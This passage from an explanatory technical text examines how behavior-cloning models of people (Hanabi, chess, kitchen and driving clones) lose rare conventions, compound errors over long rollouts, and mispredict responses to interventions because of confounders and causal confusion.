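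Before training either clone, they registered four predictions. They expected the human clone to keep the common convention about color hints but lose two rarer kinds of play, and the control to keep its source's overall pattern. They also expected the match to improve with more data, and the human clone to play less coherently with itself than the control would.

One of the rarer kinds is a response to an indirect hint, which points to one card but leads the partner to play another. Hanab.live players learn a version called the finesse, in which the card to play comes from an agreed place in the hand. In the 193 recorded cases where people played an unhinted card right after a color hint to another card, the chance of failure based on the literal facts alone was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. The other rare kind is playing the newest card when it has never been hinted. The two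 kinds overlap because a finesse often calls for such a card.

Fukushima and Puphal paired each clone with the level-5 agent for 500 games, because clones this small nearly always scored zero with copies of themselves. The table gives the convention gaps in percentage points.

| What was played | Share of plays in the released games | People, released games | People, other hanab.live games | Human clone |
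|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card that a color hint had just touched | 31.5% | +42.7 | +40.9 | +59.9 (newest cards only) |
| Any card, after a color hint to another | 1.1% | +48.9 | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Any card, after a number hint to another | 0.8% | +39.9 | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 1.1% | +37.2 | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | 0.7% | +35.3 | +43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone still followed the common convention. For the indirect hints, its plays did no better than expected from the literal facts, with a margin of error from −21.6 to +12.9 for color hints. Its plays of unhinted newest cards did far worse than expected from the literal facts, failing 95.5% of the time. The clone had learned that people sometimes play such a card, but had not learned when they do.

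Fukushima and Puphal compare the clone with the other hanab.live games, where the human gaps are +61.3 and +48.8. The released games are a fairer comparison because the clone learned from them. The human gaps in those games are smaller, at +48.9 and +37.2, but the clone still falls short of both by more than 50 points.

The control matched its source agent more closely when it was trained on more games. The correlation between their gaps across situations was 0.842 with 1,858 games, 0.916 with 5,000 and 0.967 with 20,000. With 20,000 games, the control's overall gap was 21.2 points and the agent's was 21.7. So the method can copy a set of conventions closely when it has enough games. Even the control trained on 1,858 games had a correlation of 0.929 when it was tested with the level-5 partner, the same partner used to test the human clone.

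### What the partner contributes

The comparison between the human clone and people has a weakness, because people's gaps come from games with human partners, while the clone played with a machine. Level 5 hardly ever responds to indirect hints and probably doesn't give them in the human sense. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would fail if it read one into a literal hint from level 5. Fukushima and Puphal's results suggest that such mismatches matter. Level 5's plays fail about 1% of the time after a color hint from another level-5 agent, but 13.3% of the time after one from a level-1 agent, even though level 5's policy is the same. The match between partners may also explain why the clone did better than people on ordinary color hints. In the closest comparable situations, the human gap was 51 to 52 points.

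For unhinted newest cards, a control clone of matching size with the same partner had a gap of +2.6 points, compared with the human clone's −32.0, so the partner alone can't account for the human clone's result. No such check was reported for indirect hints, so some of the drop from +61.3 to −5.7 may reflect a partner who didn't share the convention. Measuring how much would require a test with human partners.

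Level 5 has a gap of +23.5 on these plays when it partners a copy of itself, while the control's gap is +2.6. The control learned from exactly such games and then played with level 5, so its partner did share its conventions. It reproduced the overall pattern well but still lost most of the gap on these plays, which make up 0.8% of level 5's plays. This is cleaner evidence that small clones lose rare behavior, although it rests on few plays and has a wide margin of error, from −11.2 to +16.7.

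### Why rare behavior goes first

Fukushima and Puphal conclude that what the human clone lost corresponds to how often a situation appears in the training games, not to how large its gap is. This is unsurprising because the training loss averages over all recorded actions, so a situation counts only in proportion to its frequency. A Hanabi game has about 65 actions, of which about 25 are plays, so plays after an indirect color hint make up about 0.4% of all actions and plays right after an ordinary color hint about 12%. Doubling the probability a clone gives to the recorded action in every ordinary case would lower its average loss by about 0.08. Doing the same in every indirect case would lower it by 0.003.

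Few examples also make it hard to learn when a behavior occurs. In the released games, people played an unhinted card after a hint about another card only 229 times. The clone would have to learn from these plays which hints call for such a play and which card to choose, while most other hints call for something else.

The loss does not measure the consequences of a mistake. The penalty for failing to predict a play that saves the game is no greater than for failing to predict a harmless discard with the same probability. A rare response can matter a great deal to a machine's designer, for example if people usually ignore a robot but grab it when it gets too close to a child. The loss gives this response no more weight than any other equally rare behavior.

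A large convention gap doesn't necessarily make a kind of play important. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the level-5 agent from making its most convention-dependent kind of play, its score fell by 0.39 points out of 25, compared with 0.27 when they blocked equally many plays at random. The agent often made the blocked play a turn later. They couldn't use this method to measure how much indirect hints are worth to people, because none of their agents used such hints often enough.

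These losses barely show in the averages. In the hanab.live games, indirect color hints account for only 1.6 of the 26.2 points in the overall human gap, so a clone could lose those 1.6 points and still closely resemble people overall.

With more data, a clone may learn the rare behavior it otherwise loses. If the full collection of 101,096 games has the same mix as the released ones, it contains about 27,000 plays after indirect color hints. The small clone learned the common convention from half as many examples. Fukushima and Puphal limit their result to plain cloning with one set of training choices and at most about 18,000 training games. They didn't test the benchmark's own stand-in players, which have far more data and further training, and they say rare conventions might survive at that scale.

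### Whose behavior the recordings contain

The number of recordings is a poor guide to how many kinds of people they cover. Fukushima and colleagues also analyzed an older collection of Hanabi games between 228 people and three AI agents. Two people had supplied 53% of the human plays, while the median participant had played two games. The convention gap was 16.4 points when every play was weighted equally and 14.6 when every person was. The usual training loss weights every action equally, so a clone trained on this collection would mostly model those two people.

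The released hanab.live games have a different bias, because their players follow the H-Group conventions, a published set of strategies that the site's community teaches. Pairs who had barely played before still had a gap of 22.1 points, which suggests that they already knew the conventions. Someone who learned Hanabi from the rules in the box would play differently. The released games also exclude every game that scored below 13 or ended in three failed plays. This selection made it rarer for players to play cards with no hints on them, which account for 1.7% of plays there, compared with 5.4% in the less selective hanab.live collection.

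Even a clone trained on balanced data won't reproduce any individual's behaviour if it can't distinguish between people. Suppose half of all cooks always pass onions over the counter and the other half always carry them around. A clone given only the present state assigns each option a probability of 0.5, which is correct for a cook chosen at random. But in a simulation of six deliveries, it passes the onion every time in only 1 run out of 64, whereas half of real cooks do. In most runs it switches between the two methods, so a machine practising with it would mostly see behaviour that no real cook shows.

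Modeling one person usually takes more recordings than that person has made. Versions of the chess model Maia tailored to single players beat the general one only with about 5,000 games each, and did worse with 1,000. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 5,000 games would take a typical person around 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

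Their own method, Maia4All, uses other people's games to help model a new player. It starts from Maia-2 and trains it further on frequent players from every rating band, whom they call prototypes. Each prototype has up to about 2,500 games and their own embedding, instead of sharing one with the whole band. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes with the most similar play and blends their embeddings into a starting point. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only that embedding. The table shows how often each model matched the new players' moves.

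| Model | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, rating only | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Maia-2, tailored directly | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Maia4All | 53.2% | 53.3% | 53.5% | 53.7% |

Most of Maia4All's gain came with the first 20 games. Without the prototypes, even 500 games barely helped. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) tailored Maia-2 directly to 16 top players of the past, including Fischer and Kasparov, and got a similarly small gain in average accuracy, from 45.0% to 45.5%.

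Players differ measurably even though the gains are small. Sogliuzzo and colleagues compared the overall patterns of moves in different sets of games, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Sets by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while sets by different players differed by at least 0.101. Maia4All's player-matching network could identify the right person out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy from about 20 games. A player's style shows up over many moves but changes the most likely choice in only a few positions, so move-matching accuracy is a weak test of whether a clone has captured an individual.

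Twenty games are enough for Maia4All only because it also has many thousands of games from similar players. When Tang and colleagues took their prototypes from only weak, only average or only strong players, accuracy fell. They simulated new players by hiding most of the games of people with long playing histories, so the twenty-game result may not carry over to people who have played only twenty.

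## How errors grow when a clone is run forward

If a clone sends a cook the wrong way in a rollout, its next prediction starts from a square where the real cook would not have been. Covariate shift is a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it encounters in use. It can cause compounding error, in which one wrong action leads to unfamiliar situations and so to more wrong actions. A clone with good one-step scores may therefore predict poorly what people would be doing 400 steps later, which the inaction baseline requires by the end of a kitchen game.

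### One slip and the steps after it

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from a clone's errors can grow with the square of the rollout's length. Here $T$ is the number of steps in the rollout, not the transition function as before. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$, so it can't exceed $T$. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. At an average step of the demonstrator's games, the clone takes a different action, which we call a slip, with probability $\epsilon$.

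Until the first slip, the rollout is identical to the demonstrator's game, so the clone's chance of slipping is the one measured on the demonstrator's own situations. Added up over all $T$ steps, these chances come to $T\epsilon$, and the probability of any slip can't be higher than that. Recordings don't show what the clone does after a slip, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every step from then on. There are at most $T$ such steps, which gives

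$$J(\hat\pi_H) \le J(\pi_H) + T \cdot T\epsilon = J(\pi_H) + T^2\epsilon.$$

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a task called Cliff, in which a single wrong action drops the clone into a state it can never leave. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example from the 2010 paper in which the clone's cost is $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi_H) + T^2\epsilon$. A cliff produces this cost if all the clone's errors occur on the first step. The clone then falls immediately with probability $\epsilon T$, for a total cost of $T$, and otherwise does as well as the demonstrator.

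The table shows a cliff where the clone has the same 1% chance of slipping at every step, independently of the steps before.

| Steps | Chance of no slip | Average steps lost to a fall | Worst-case bound, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 | 100 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 303 | 1,600 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the loss. The loss can't keep growing this fast, because a clone can't lose more steps than the rollout has. The bound equals the largest possible loss at 100 steps and is four times the largest possible loss at 400, so it doesn't limit the loss in a complete kitchen game. In general, the bound is useful only for rollouts shorter than $1/\epsilon$ steps.

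A clone whose error rate falls toward zero can still fail when a single slip sends it off a cliff. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) considers a clone that slips at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. Its chance of surviving the first $t$ steps is $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \dots \times \frac{t}{t+1}$, which also equals $1/(t+1)$. By the end of step 99, the clone has a 99% chance of having fallen, even though its chance of slipping at that step is only 1%.

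In other tasks, errors can cancel. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In a rollout, that earlier item is the model's own prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12.$$

This fits a sequence of yes-or-no answers in which one slip reverses all later answers until another slip reverses them back. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the model makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps and 175 in 400. The total still grows quadratically at first, but growth later becomes linear, with about half of all new answers wrong.

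Wrong turns do less harm in a kitchen than on a cliff because a cook can turn back. Ross and colleagues account for this with $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If people need three steps to recover, a clone with a 1% error rate loses at most 12 of 400 steps. But here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the clone's own rollouts. The recordings alone can't provide it, so measuring it requires asking people what they would do in the situations the clone reaches. A person may recover easily from a situation that the clone can't handle. In Loop, another of Swamy and colleagues' examples, the clone enters a state that the demonstrator never visited and can go on making errors there until the end.

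### A bound that does not grow with length

The quadratic bound treats $\epsilon$ as fixed, however long the games are, but longer games also contain more recorded actions to learn from. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the extra data can cancel the growth completely if engineers fit the clone with log loss.

The probability of a complete game is the product of the player's action probabilities and the probabilities in the game's rules. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the part from the rules is the same for every clone. Minimizing log loss one action at a time therefore selects the clone under which the recorded games, taken as wholes, are most probable. Statisticians have long known how close such a fit comes to the true distribution. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies the fit can choose from, $|\Pi|$ their number and $n$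 the number of recorded games, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_{\mathrm{Hel}}^2\big(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi_H}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the distribution over complete games under policy $\pi$. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of $(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$ over all possible games, where $p$ and $q$ are a game's probabilities under the two policies. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no game in common. The clone's probability for any event is off by at most the square root of this sum.

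Suppose there are a million candidate policies and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 1,000 recorded games, the squared distance is at most 0.034, so the clone's probability that the pot is full at a given timestep is off by at most 0.18, whether that is timestep 10 or timestep 400. With 100,000 games, this limit falls to 0.018. With the eight games behind each kitchen clone, the bound on the squared distance is 4.2, which is above the maximum possible value of 2, so it gives no information either. A neural network can also represent far more than a million policies, although versions of the result exist for infinite sets.

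The two bounds don't contradict each other. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a demonstrator who never varies, the probability of any slip in a whole game is at most four times the squared distance, or about 0.13 with 1,000 games. If slips are independent, a clone must have an error rate below 0.0004 per step to meet that limit over 400 steps. A clone that slips on 1% of steps in games of that length either had too little data or violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

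The guarantee requires the candidates to include the demonstrator's true policy, a condition called realizability. The number of candidates must not grow with the length of the game. This holds if the clone uses the same weights at every step, as the chess, Hanabi and kitchen clones do. With a separate policy for each timestep, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$, and so would the bound. Training must also find the candidate with the lowest loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The recorded games must be independent, and the rollout must take place in the same environment as the recordings. For a cook, the environment includes the partner, so the guarantee doesn't cover a machine partner that acts differently from the recorded ones.

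Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with neural networks as demonstrators. They gave each clone the same network design as its demonstrator, so the true policy was sure to be among the candidates. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow noticeably with the number of steps. It did grow when the task was to close a series of brackets in the right order, because longer series need a more complicated policy. These experiments support the theorem where its main assumption holds by design, which no one can arrange with human demonstrators.

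### Demonstrators who vary

People often choose differently in the same situation, so counting every mismatch as a slip is misleading. Maia-3 matches 57% of chess moves, so it would almost never reproduce a person's whole game, but neither would another player of the same strength. When the demonstrator's choices vary, $\epsilon$ has to measure the difference between the person's action probabilities and the clone's. Suppose a person puts an onion in the pot with probability 0.70 and the clone does so with probability 0.71. One can pair their random choices so that they differ only 1% of the time, and the argument about the first slip then works as before.

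That argument allows the two distributions to differ by as much as 0.63 after 100 steps, since the chance of no slip is 0.37. The actual difference depends on the kind of error. Small probabilities on actions people never take can distort a rollout more than equally large errors about common choices. If people took one of two actions with probability 0.70 at every step and the clone took it with probability 0.71, the probability of any event over 100 steps would differ by at most 0.11, because people's own variation hides most of such a small error. But if the clone gives 1% to something nobody ever does, such as stepping off a cliff, 63% of its rollouts will contain that action after 100 steps, and none of the real games will.

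The bound by Foster and colleagues on the distance between whole-game distributions also holds for demonstrators who vary, but the clone's average performance then improves more slowly with more data. Halving the worst-case shortfall generally takes four times as many games, compared with twice as many for a demonstrator who never varies. If every step can earn a reward, the number of games needed for a fixed level of accuracy can grow with $T^2$, even if the learner can question the demonstrator during training. It grows only in proportion to $T$ if no single choice makes much difference to the final result.

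### When no candidate is right

The kitchen clones almost certainly violate realizability. Their input is only the present state, reduced to 64 numbers, while a real cook remembers what their partner has just been doing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of mismatch as one way the assumption can fail.

Log loss can select a poor candidate even when a good one is available. The best candidate may be within a squared distance $d^2$ of the demonstrator, while the one with the lowest log loss is at a squared distance of order $d^2T$, up to a fixed ceiling. This error remains even with unlimited data.

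For example, suppose 99 cooks out of 100 pause on 10% of steps, and the hundredth has left the keyboard and pauses on all of them. If every candidate clone has a single fixed probability of pausing, minimizing log loss gives the overall average, 10.9%. The difference from 10% barely matters in a 10-step rollout. Over 400 steps, the clone pauses about 44 times on average, compared with 40 for an ordinary cook, whose total typically varies by about 6. Over 10,000 steps, it pauses about 1,090 times instead of 1,000, while the ordinary cook's total varies by only about 30, so most of the clone's rollouts no longer look like ordinary play. A clone with a 10% probability would match 99 of the 100 cooks exactly at any rollout length, but it has a higher log loss because it predicts the absent cook's steps so badly.

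Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid a factor of order $T$ in the worst case. Methods that compare complete games can avoid this factor in principle, but the known method is impractical. They also show that, for a simple class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth.

### Continuous actions

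Drivers and pedestrians choose from a continuous range of speeds and directions. A clone of a driver will almost never match the driver's steering angle exactly, so by the earlier definition it slips at every step. How far it ends up from the driver's path depends instead on whether small deviations shrink or grow. A deviation that shrinks by 10% per step soon becomes negligible, while one that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

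The error of a cloned policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where deviations die out quickly if nobody acts and also die out when the demonstrator is in control. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* for clones whose action changes smoothly with the situation and is either fully determined by it or subject to random noise of the same size everywhere.

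The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Each has a demonstrator whose corrections keep that system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would copy neither demonstrator well. A clone that copies the corrections well will destabilize one of the two systems, where its small errors will grow.

Simchowitz and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation of such a system. An ordinary clone drifted far from the demonstrator's path. Diffusion policies, which can represent complicated random choices, did better, and they improved again when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. Applying no control caused larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, and by the end they were smaller than those of every learned policy.

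This is a worst case, and it isn't clear how often real systems come close to it. The walking figure in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its clone did not get noticeably worse over longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path. Human recordings may have some of this spread because people vary, but each case would need checking to see if there is enough. If the system itself amplifies deviations, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors.

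### Doing the task and reproducing what people do

Most of these results concern $J$, the cost or reward of a task, because most researchers in this field want a machine that does a job as well as its demonstrator. Swamy and colleagues formalize this aim as matching the demonstrator's average on every quantity the reward could depend on, so that the clone performs equally well whatever the reward is. Answering a counterfactual question instead requires the probabilities of the different courses of action people might take, including their pauses, detours and mistakes.

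A clone can match the average human result and still predict individual games badly. Suppose half of all pairs of cooks serve 5 soups in a game and the other half serve 15. A clone that always serves 10 has the right average, but no real pair serves 10. A clone that plays better than people is also a poor predictor, although this does not show up in the usual measure, which only counts how far a clone scores below people. If the clone fills the pot sooner than a person would have, a side-effect baseline built on it will contain a soup that nobody would have made.

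When a clone can easily recover from its errors, this helps it complete the task much more than it helps it predict the person. Suppose the clone goes left around the counter where the person would have gone right. If both routes take equally long, the soup still arrives on time, but the simulated person is in the wrong place for several steps. That error matters when a machine uses the prediction to plan its own path across the same floor.

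Foster and colleagues give an example in which a learner can perform exactly as well as the demonstrator yet be useless for predicting the demonstrator's first action. In a two-step task, the demonstrator's first action follows a random pattern so complicated that learning it takes a very large number of recordings. A learner that can question the demonstrator doesn't need to learn the pattern, because it can take some other first action and learn how to correct for it at the second step.

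If a clone's distribution over complete games is close to the human one, its average performance must be close too. The horizon-free bound therefore covers both behavior and performance, as long as its assumptions hold. But a good score is weak evidence that a clone's rollouts resemble what people do.

### Cooks that freeze

Carroll and colleagues saw a simple form of this failure in their simulated kitchen. Their clones sometimes got stuck repeating an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other. A person would soon try something else, but these clones have no memory, so their action probabilities stay the same until the state changes.

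Such a standoff lasts longer when the clones are more confident. Suppose two clones face each other in a narrow passage, each steps forward with probability 0.98, and any other action by either one frees them. The standoff then lasts 25 timesteps on average. With a probability of 0.999, the average is 500, which is longer than the whole game, and with 0.5 it is between one and two. In the recordings, a cook who is walking usually keeps walking, so high confidence may add very little to the clone's log loss there, even though it can keep two clones stuck for the rest of the game in a rollout.

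Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a stuck clone take a random action. This gets the game moving again, which is enough for a practice partner. It doesn't make the clone a better model of how people resolve a standoff, because people don't choose at random. One might step back to let the other pass, and after a few collisions the two might settle on who goes first. Most of the clones still matched average human scores in three layouts, so matching the human average doesn't show that a clone handles standoffs realistically.

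Removing a clone's randomness can make it more likely to freeze. Carroll and colleagues made their clones deterministic for a test with a planning algorithm, to keep the computation manageable. When the planner used one clone to predict its partner but cooked with the other, the two got stuck, and the planner could do much worse than it did with a correct model of its partner.

### Hanabi clones that always score zero

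Fukushima and Puphal's small Hanabi clones show the clearest collapse. When the clone of human players played with a copy of itself, it scored zero in 100.0% of games. The control clone, which copied an AI agent that averages about 24 points out of 25, scored zero in 97.2%. Both clones had still learned common habits of the players they copied.

Part of the reason is the way Hanabi is scored. Researchers normally give a pair zero if it loses its third life, however many cards it has already placed. If each of the 25 or so plays in a game fails independently with probability 0.05, close to the human rate, the pair loses all three lives in about 13% of games. That rises to 90% at a failure rate of 0.2 and 99% at 0.3, so a clone can make most of its plays successfully and still score zero almost every time.

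Self-play also doubles the opportunities for error. Each clone has to interpret hints that its partner gives in the wrong situations, and its own mistakes put the partner in strange situations. If two kitchen clones each made mistakes independently on 1% of steps, the chance that neither made one in 400 steps would be 0.0003, compared with 0.02 for one clone. Self-play is therefore a harder test than a rollout with one simulated person and a machine, and it is closer to what a baseline requires when several people share the room.

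The zeros don't show how much of the collapse comes from compounding, because the clones may have played badly from the first turn, before any unfamiliar situation arose. Comparing how often their plays failed early and late in the game, in situations of similar risk, would help separate the two causes. The human clone did slightly worse than the control, as Fukushima and Puphal had predicted, but both clones were so close to total failure that the difference of 2.8 percentage points is weak evidence that human play is harder to copy.

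## Why a fit to recorded behavior does not settle the response to an intervention

Rollout errors can build up even if the machine acts exactly like the partners in the recordings. But designers usually want a clone because the machine will act differently, and then the clone can be wrong from the first step, however well it fits the recordings. This can happen because people were responding to something that nobody recorded, or because the recordings contain very few examples of the machine's action. Even a clone with exactly the right probabilities does not determine what one particular person would have done in an episode that has already happened.

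### A courtesy cue that nobody recorded

In an invented example, a driver wants to merge into a busy lane where a second driver is approaching. In 40% of such encounters, the second driver gives a courtesy cue, such as a small wave, that the cameras don't record. The first driver merges 90% of the time with the cue and 10% of the time without it. The second driver yields to 95% of merges that follow a cue and 30% of those that don't.

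In 100 encounters there are 42 merges, 36 with a cue and 6 without. The second driver yields to about 34 of the 36 and 2 of the 6, which makes 36 out of 42, or 86%. A clone that fits the recordings perfectly will predict this figure. Now suppose a machine that can't see the cue merges in every encounter. Only 40% of its merges follow a cue, so

$$P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{merge})) = 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.56.$$

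The clone predicts that 14 drivers in 100 won't yield, and in fact 44 won't.

More recordings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. The data would look the same if there were no cues, drivers merged at random in 42% of encounters, and others yielded to 86% of merges. In that case, the probability that a driver yields when the machine merges would be 0.86. Without further assumptions, the recordings only narrow this probability to a range. In 36% of encounters, one driver merged and the other yielded. In 58%, nobody merged, so what the second driver would have done is unknown. The probability is 0.36 if none of those drivers would have yielded and 0.94 if all of them would have.

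The cue is a confounder because it affects both merging and yielding. If the cameras had captured it, an analyst could have calculated the 56% from the recordings by averaging the yielding rates with and without the cue, weighted by how often each case occurs. This would work only if there were no other hidden causes and people sometimes merged without the cue. The clone's 86% would be correct for a machine that noticed the cue and responded to it as human drivers do.

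Recordings may also not show which of two parties is responding to the other. Déletang and colleagues put two artificial agents, one red and one blue, in a corridor. The leader stepped left or right at random, and the imitator tried to step the same way at the same moment, but moved at random 10% of the time. The probability that the blue agent was the leader stayed at 0.5 no matter which steps were observed. When the researchers pushed the red agent left and the blue one stepped right, that probability rose to 0.823. A clone fitted to such recordings could predict either agent's step from the other's, but if a machine took the imitator's place, the leader wouldn't respond to it.

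### Predictions that use the rest of the plan

Predictions can go wrong in a similar way even if the recordings contain everything relevant. Some models for self-driving cars predict where other road users will go, given the car's planned path for the next few seconds. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, a 2021 paper, proposes such a model and poses the interventional question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" In training, though, the model receives paths that drivers took while adjusting to the people around them, so the later part of a path contains clues about what those people did earlier.

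*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Chen Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) demonstrates the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 meters from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is going 8 meters per second and the robot's 5, so the robot would normally give way, but it accelerates hard to 10 meters per second. When both cars drive like people, the slower one rarely accelerates like this unless the other has already started to slow down. Conditioning on the robot's path therefore selects the runs in which the human gives way. The conditional prediction was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers made the robot follow the path whatever the other car did, the human sometimes failed to yield, and otherwise braked much later than predicted.

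They then examined Trajectron++, an existing prediction model, on recordings of real traffic. They split the car's next six seconds into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the model's predictions for the first two seconds. Nothing a car does in the third second can affect what others did in the first, so the two later parts should have contributed nothing. On average, each contributed about a third as much as the first part. When they removed the connection that supplied the whole plan at once, these contributions fell to nearly zero.

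Removing the information from the future also worsened the model's log loss on the recordings, from 1.61 to 1.77. A version that wasn't given the plan scored 1.86. Choosing between the models by log loss would therefore have favored the one that used information from the future. Tang and colleagues argue that accuracy on recordings always favors such a model, because the recorded drivers were reacting to each other. The scores varied widely between traffic scenes, and the researchers didn't test either model on a road, so it is unknown how much harm the flaw would do. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, list the validity of simulated responses under intervention among the issues that earlier surveys left out.

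A clone that predicts one action at a time from the situation so far avoids this flaw because it never receives the rest of the plan, but it can still miss the courtesy cue. Another solution is to assume there is no backward influence. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the goal a person had in mind from the goal they choose once the robot has a plan. Its model infers the first goal only from what has happened so far. It predicts the second with a formula that favors goals near the person and far from the robot's goal, and penalizes changes of mind. The researchers chose this formula using their own judgment, so the accuracy of its predictions depends on how good that judgment was.

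### Actions mistaken for evidence

A clone with memory takes earlier actions as input, and these can carry information about what the recorded people knew. In the merging example, observing a merge raises the probability that there was a cue from 0.40 to 0.86. But if a planning program inserts a merge into the clone's input, the clone's predictions shift in the same way, although the planner had no information about any cue. This mistake can affect later predictions, such as whether the second driver will also let the next car in.

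*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the "self-delusion" that results when a model treats its own actions as evidence in this way. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model of the expert's games learns that opening a box leads to a prize with probability 1. If the model chooses a box without knowing where the prize is, the true probability of a prize is 1/2, but the model still predicts 1 whichever box it picks.

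Their longer example has five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model of this expert starts by giving each machine an equal chance of being the best, then plays the third one and wins nothing. The probability that this machine is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 0.33 despite the loss, and the model becomes more likely to play the same machine again. In three runs of 20 rounds, such a model settled on the wrong machine twice. In three runs where the model learned only from the payouts, not from its own choices, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

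When modeling people, it is correct to draw some inferences from simulated actions. If a simulated cook has passed two onions over the counter, the clone should make a third pass more likely, because some cooks do this habitually. The simulated cook could be any of the recorded cooks, so the first two passes are evidence of that cook's habits. The location of the prize, however, is a fact about the world that the simulated action can't change.

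Ortega and colleagues say that self-delusion would remain even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of events. They propose having an expert respond during training to situations the model's own actions produce, and fitting the model to those responses. Correcting self-delusion from recordings alone was an open problem, which they thought would require assumptions about the hidden factor. Self-delusion disappears if the model can observe that factor, and is small if the model's observations nearly reveal it.

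### Brake lights and copied actions

A clone can also rely on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking accurately from the light, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well. Déletang and colleagues' maze agent, which steered by the floor instead of the pill, failed for a similar reason.

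The most common misleading input is the person's previous action. Suppose a driver brakes once in every 200 timesteps, for 10 steps in a row. A clone that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it matches 99% of recorded actions. In a rollout that starts with the brake off, the clone never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a 2020 paper, calls this the copycat problem.

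De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of adding the previous action to the inputs of clones for several simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the clones with this added input had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite a simulated driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a clone with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without but collided almost twice as often.

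This complicates the case for giving clones more history. Including earlier moves as input improved Maia-3's accuracy on recorded chess positions, but tests on recordings can't show whether such a gain comes from useful information about the player or from a shortcut that will fail in a rollout. If a kitchen clone received its previous action as input, it might walk into an obstacle even more persistently than Carroll and colleagues' clones did.

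To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden. Hiding different inputs gives different versions of the network. They searched for the right version either by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the versions disagreed, or by letting the versions act and comparing their scores. On two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs removed most of the harm. In the Atari games, only comparing scores worked. But comparing scores selects the version that performs best at the task, which may not be the one that best predicts a person.

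Other methods need less. The copycat paper's method needs only recordings, because the misleading input is known in advance to be the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that researchers can often choose the state in which a demonstration starts. Its method requires no further questions to the demonstrator and, under certain assumptions, never hides an input that really affects the demonstrator's choices. The paper demonstrates the method on two simulated control systems. In the kitchen, researchers could start games with the cooks in randomly chosen positions, so that a cook's position no longer reveals what she has just been doing.

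### Actions that are rare in the recordings

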